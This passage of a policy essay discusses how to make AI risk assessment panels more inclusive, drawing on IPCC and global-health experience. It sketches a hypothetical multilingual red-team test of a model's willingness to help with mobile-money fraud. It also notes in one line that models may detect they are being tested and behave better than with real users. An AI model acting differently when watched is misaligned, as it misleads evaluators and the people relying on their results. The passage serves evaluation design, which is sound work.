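A small team with good contacts at the leading companies can start work as soon as a new model comes out, because it doesn't have to train members, arrange translations or wait for forty people in a dozen time zones. Pouget and colleagues accept that greater inclusion reduces speed and clarity of purpose. AI changes so quickly that a well-balanced report on last year's systems could do more harm than a narrow one on current systems.

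The UN panel's quick first report suggests that a diverse group of authors needn't be slow, though that report was much shorter than the Safety Report. The IPCC's worst delays came from needing governments to agree, and neither AI report requires government agreement.

Assessments have to be accurate as well as fast, and rival estimates can expose mistakes, as WHO's and IHME's did for malaria. If one group of well-connected experts writes both the research and the assessment, fewer people can spot a mistake. It makes sense to leave the most demanding tests to a few well-equipped teams, as southern Africa did with the sequencing that found Omicron. Many more people could share the work of choosing what to test and checking the results without slowing those teams down.

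### Lessons for a panel on antimicrobial resistance

People designing a panel on antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs meant to kill them, have also looked to the IPCC. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* offered advice for a workshop in Lagos in April 2025. Hughes also co-wrote the 2017 study that examined which IPCC authors had the standing to define mitigation.

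Her main warning is that giving people access doesn't ensure they take part. About 120 member governments usually attend IPCC plenaries, but only about 40 take an active part in the decisions. About half of developing countries' focal points nominated authors for the fourth assessment, compared with over 90% of developed countries'. Paying for a delegate's flight doesn't help a ministry that has nobody to read the drafts or find candidates. An AI panel would face the same problem, and the UN panel's members note that even most advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up.

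Hughes also advises designers to identify who will have to act on the findings and to involve those people in producing them. If governments aren't the main users, an intergovernmental panel may be the wrong choice. The people who have to act on drug resistance include doctors, farmers and drug companies as well as ministers. For AI, they include the developers, who decide when to release a model.

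Involving AI developers is riskier than involving doctors, because the assessment covers the developers' own products. In its early years the IPCC let business and environmental groups intervene during the line-by-line approval of summaries. It restricted this in 1995, after an American industry coalition seemed to be working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations to slow a session down. The same limit would suit AI assessments. Developers could supply evidence and correct errors, but they shouldn't decide the wording.

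Training and equipping laboratories almost anywhere would improve an assessment of drug resistance, because any hospital with a suitable laboratory can find out which drugs still work on its patients, and nobody elsewhere already has that information. For AI, the same remedy would help mainly with risks that can be studied at a field site, unless the laboratories also get access to the models.

### The remedies compared

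The table sets out the main remedies from climate science and global health and what each would need in AI.

| Remedy | What made it work or fail | Does this exist in AI? | What AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced author lists | Selectors aimed for balance and found candidates, but the authors still relied on Northern research | Yes, both parts | Evidence for the authors to use |
| Paired co-chairs | Both help to choose authors, but the staff mostly sat with the richer country's co-chair | The UN panel has the pairing | Technical staff for both co-chairs |
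| Travel and staff support | Travel money didn't buy time, while assistants did | Yes, though most meetings are online | Paid time, assistants and computing |
| Commissioned regional studies | Teams finished in time for authors to cite them | Yes, for risks with a field site | Tests that researchers can repeat on new models |
| Authorship rules | Easy to check, but they seldom gave local researchers the lead | Partly, because much research appears outside journals | Rules at conferences and in data agreements |
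| Training with posts | Trainees had long support and a job to return to | Weakly, because companies pay so much more | Permanent posts with access to models |
| Outside critics | They could see the data and the formula | Only for published work | Published methods and independent access |

Balancing authorship across countries is the easiest remedy to copy, as the UN panel shows, but it is the least effective on its own. If a company hasn't published a safety test, panel members can't assess it, whether they come from Senegal or the United States.

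The IPCC pairs co-chairs from developed and developing countries, but this formally fair arrangement can leave one side with most of the resources. Hughes writes that nearly all of the technical staff used to work at the richer co-chair's institution, which let that institution's ideas and contacts dominate the reports. Slade and colleagues report that some staff worked alongside the co-chair from the developing country in the sixth cycle. The UN panel partly avoids the problem because a UN office coordinates its secretariat. But one of its co-chairs, Bengio, can draw on the AI institute he founded in Montréal, while the other, Ressa, co-founded a news organisation. Giving Ressa a few technical staff of her own would make the pairing more equal.

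Travel money matters less to a panel that does most of its work online. Slade and colleagues point out that a year's broadband and software could cost less than a single flight, and that some IPCC authors couldn't use Google Docs because of where they lived. AI panels will probably have similar trouble with AI tools, since developers don't offer their models in every country. Research assistants would help an AI panel at least as much as they help the IPCC, because a member with a full teaching load could read the results of a hundred tests but probably couldn't also run the tests.

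Any agreement on access should also outlast the people who negotiate it. The staff of the IPCC's physical-science group persuaded several publishers to give authors free access to journals for the fourth assessment, published in 2007. The plan was to extend this to every group for the fifth, but the mitigation group couldn't offer it, and authors in the sixth cycle had to rely on the UN library instead. Slade and colleagues describe the working groups as seven-year franchises that lose most of their staff after each cycle. If an AI panel's access to models depends on one official's friendship with someone at a company, it may end when either of them leaves.

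### Regional tests and secure access

Commissioned climate studies helped the IPCC when they met its deadline, but an AI study that tests one model may be out of date by the time it is published. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Funders should therefore pay mainly for tests that local teams can run again on each new model. The teams would have to keep the questions private, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill.

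Suppose a team in Kampala writes 500 requests for help committing mobile-money fraud, each in both English and Luganda. The developer lets the team run them over a secure connection, so the team can see the model's answers but can't copy its weights. The model helps with 10 of the English requests (2%) and 60 of the Luganda ones (12%). The developer gets a month to correct factual errors and to ask the team to withhold details that would help criminals, but it can't stop the team from publishing the two percentages. When the next model comes out, the team runs the same requests and reports whether the gap has closed.

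This would give an assessment's authors evidence that didn't exist before, as AIACC's regional studies did for the IPCC. It would also help the developer, because the company may have no one who could have written the Luganda requests.

Developers might still refuse. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect confidential data from companies, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. Governments could encourage honest reporting by requiring it, or by shielding companies from some of the legal consequences of the problems they disclose. A national AI safety institute could act as the intermediary. But most of these institutes are in rich countries, so a team in Kampala could depend on officials in London or Washington as well as on the company. A regional institute owned jointly by several African governments would have a better claim to ask on the team's behalf.

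Secure access of this kind has limits. Some methods for detecting whether a model is being dishonest require data from inside the model, not just its answers. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave better than they would with a real fraudster. Governments will probably restrict access to the most powerful models on security grounds, as the UN panel's members acknowledge, and developers are unlikely to let dozens of universities probe their models' most dangerous capabilities. To assess those risks, a few evaluators from outside the producing countries could work on secondment at the institutes that already have access.

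### Credit, training and dependence

Conferences would be better placed than journals to enforce authorship rules in AI research. Pouget and colleagues explain that important AI research often appears without peer review because the researchers don't want to wait, so a rule enforced by journals, as in medicine, would miss much of it. NeurIPS alone received over 25,000 submissions in 2025 and already has a reproducibility checklist and an ethics review. Its organisers could add a question about who collected the data in a study of a particular country or language, and whether any of those people are authors.

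Teams could still add a token author, as they do in global health. Groups that own valuable recordings or texts in a local language can go further by making joint analysis a condition of sharing them. IeDEA's southern African branch, which studies HIV, has a similar rule.

Training is harder to carry over. A five-year doctorate spans about 15 doublings at the four-month rate, so a student who learned only the details of today's models would graduate with outdated knowledge. Skills such as designing fair tests, measuring uncertainty and interviewing fraud victims will stay useful for longer. The UN panel's members suggest regional AI residencies, joint doctorates and retention programmes. The health programmes' experience suggests that a permanent post at home matters more than the course. The post would also have to come with access to models, because without it a good evaluator would have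 another reason to join a company.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, raises a harder objection to capacity building. If poorer countries get their computing, expertise and investment from the same few Northern companies, they may become more dependent on them. This problem is especially serious for evaluators, because an institute that tests a company's models with free computing from that company may hesitate to publish a bad result when it could lose the computing. Refusing all company help would leave many institutes with no access at all, so it would be better for several governments or foundations to pay for computing through a common fund. Companies could contribute to the fund without choosing which institutes receive the money.

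### Outside critics

Agarwal and Narain could recalculate the World Resources Institute's figures in 1991 because the institute had published its estimates and its method. Outside critics of AI assessments have far fewer published figures to recalculate.

Critics can still find problems in what is public. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel's members criticise developers for assessing their own systems, but rely on evidence from developers, or from groups close to them, for many claims about capabilities. One example is the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete. That figure may be right, but readers should know who measured it and how. The panel could quickly fix two other problems the critics note. It named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and its report contains no declarations of members' interests.

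Governments could make AI companies give critics better evidence if enough of the companies' customers live in their countries. Kenya could ask on its own for independent tests in Swahili before a developer sells a model there, but the developer might choose not to sell in Kenya. It would find it much harder to give up sales in the whole African Union, or in India. Countries that want their own experts to check AI systems may therefore get further by negotiating for access together than by asking for more seats on a panel.
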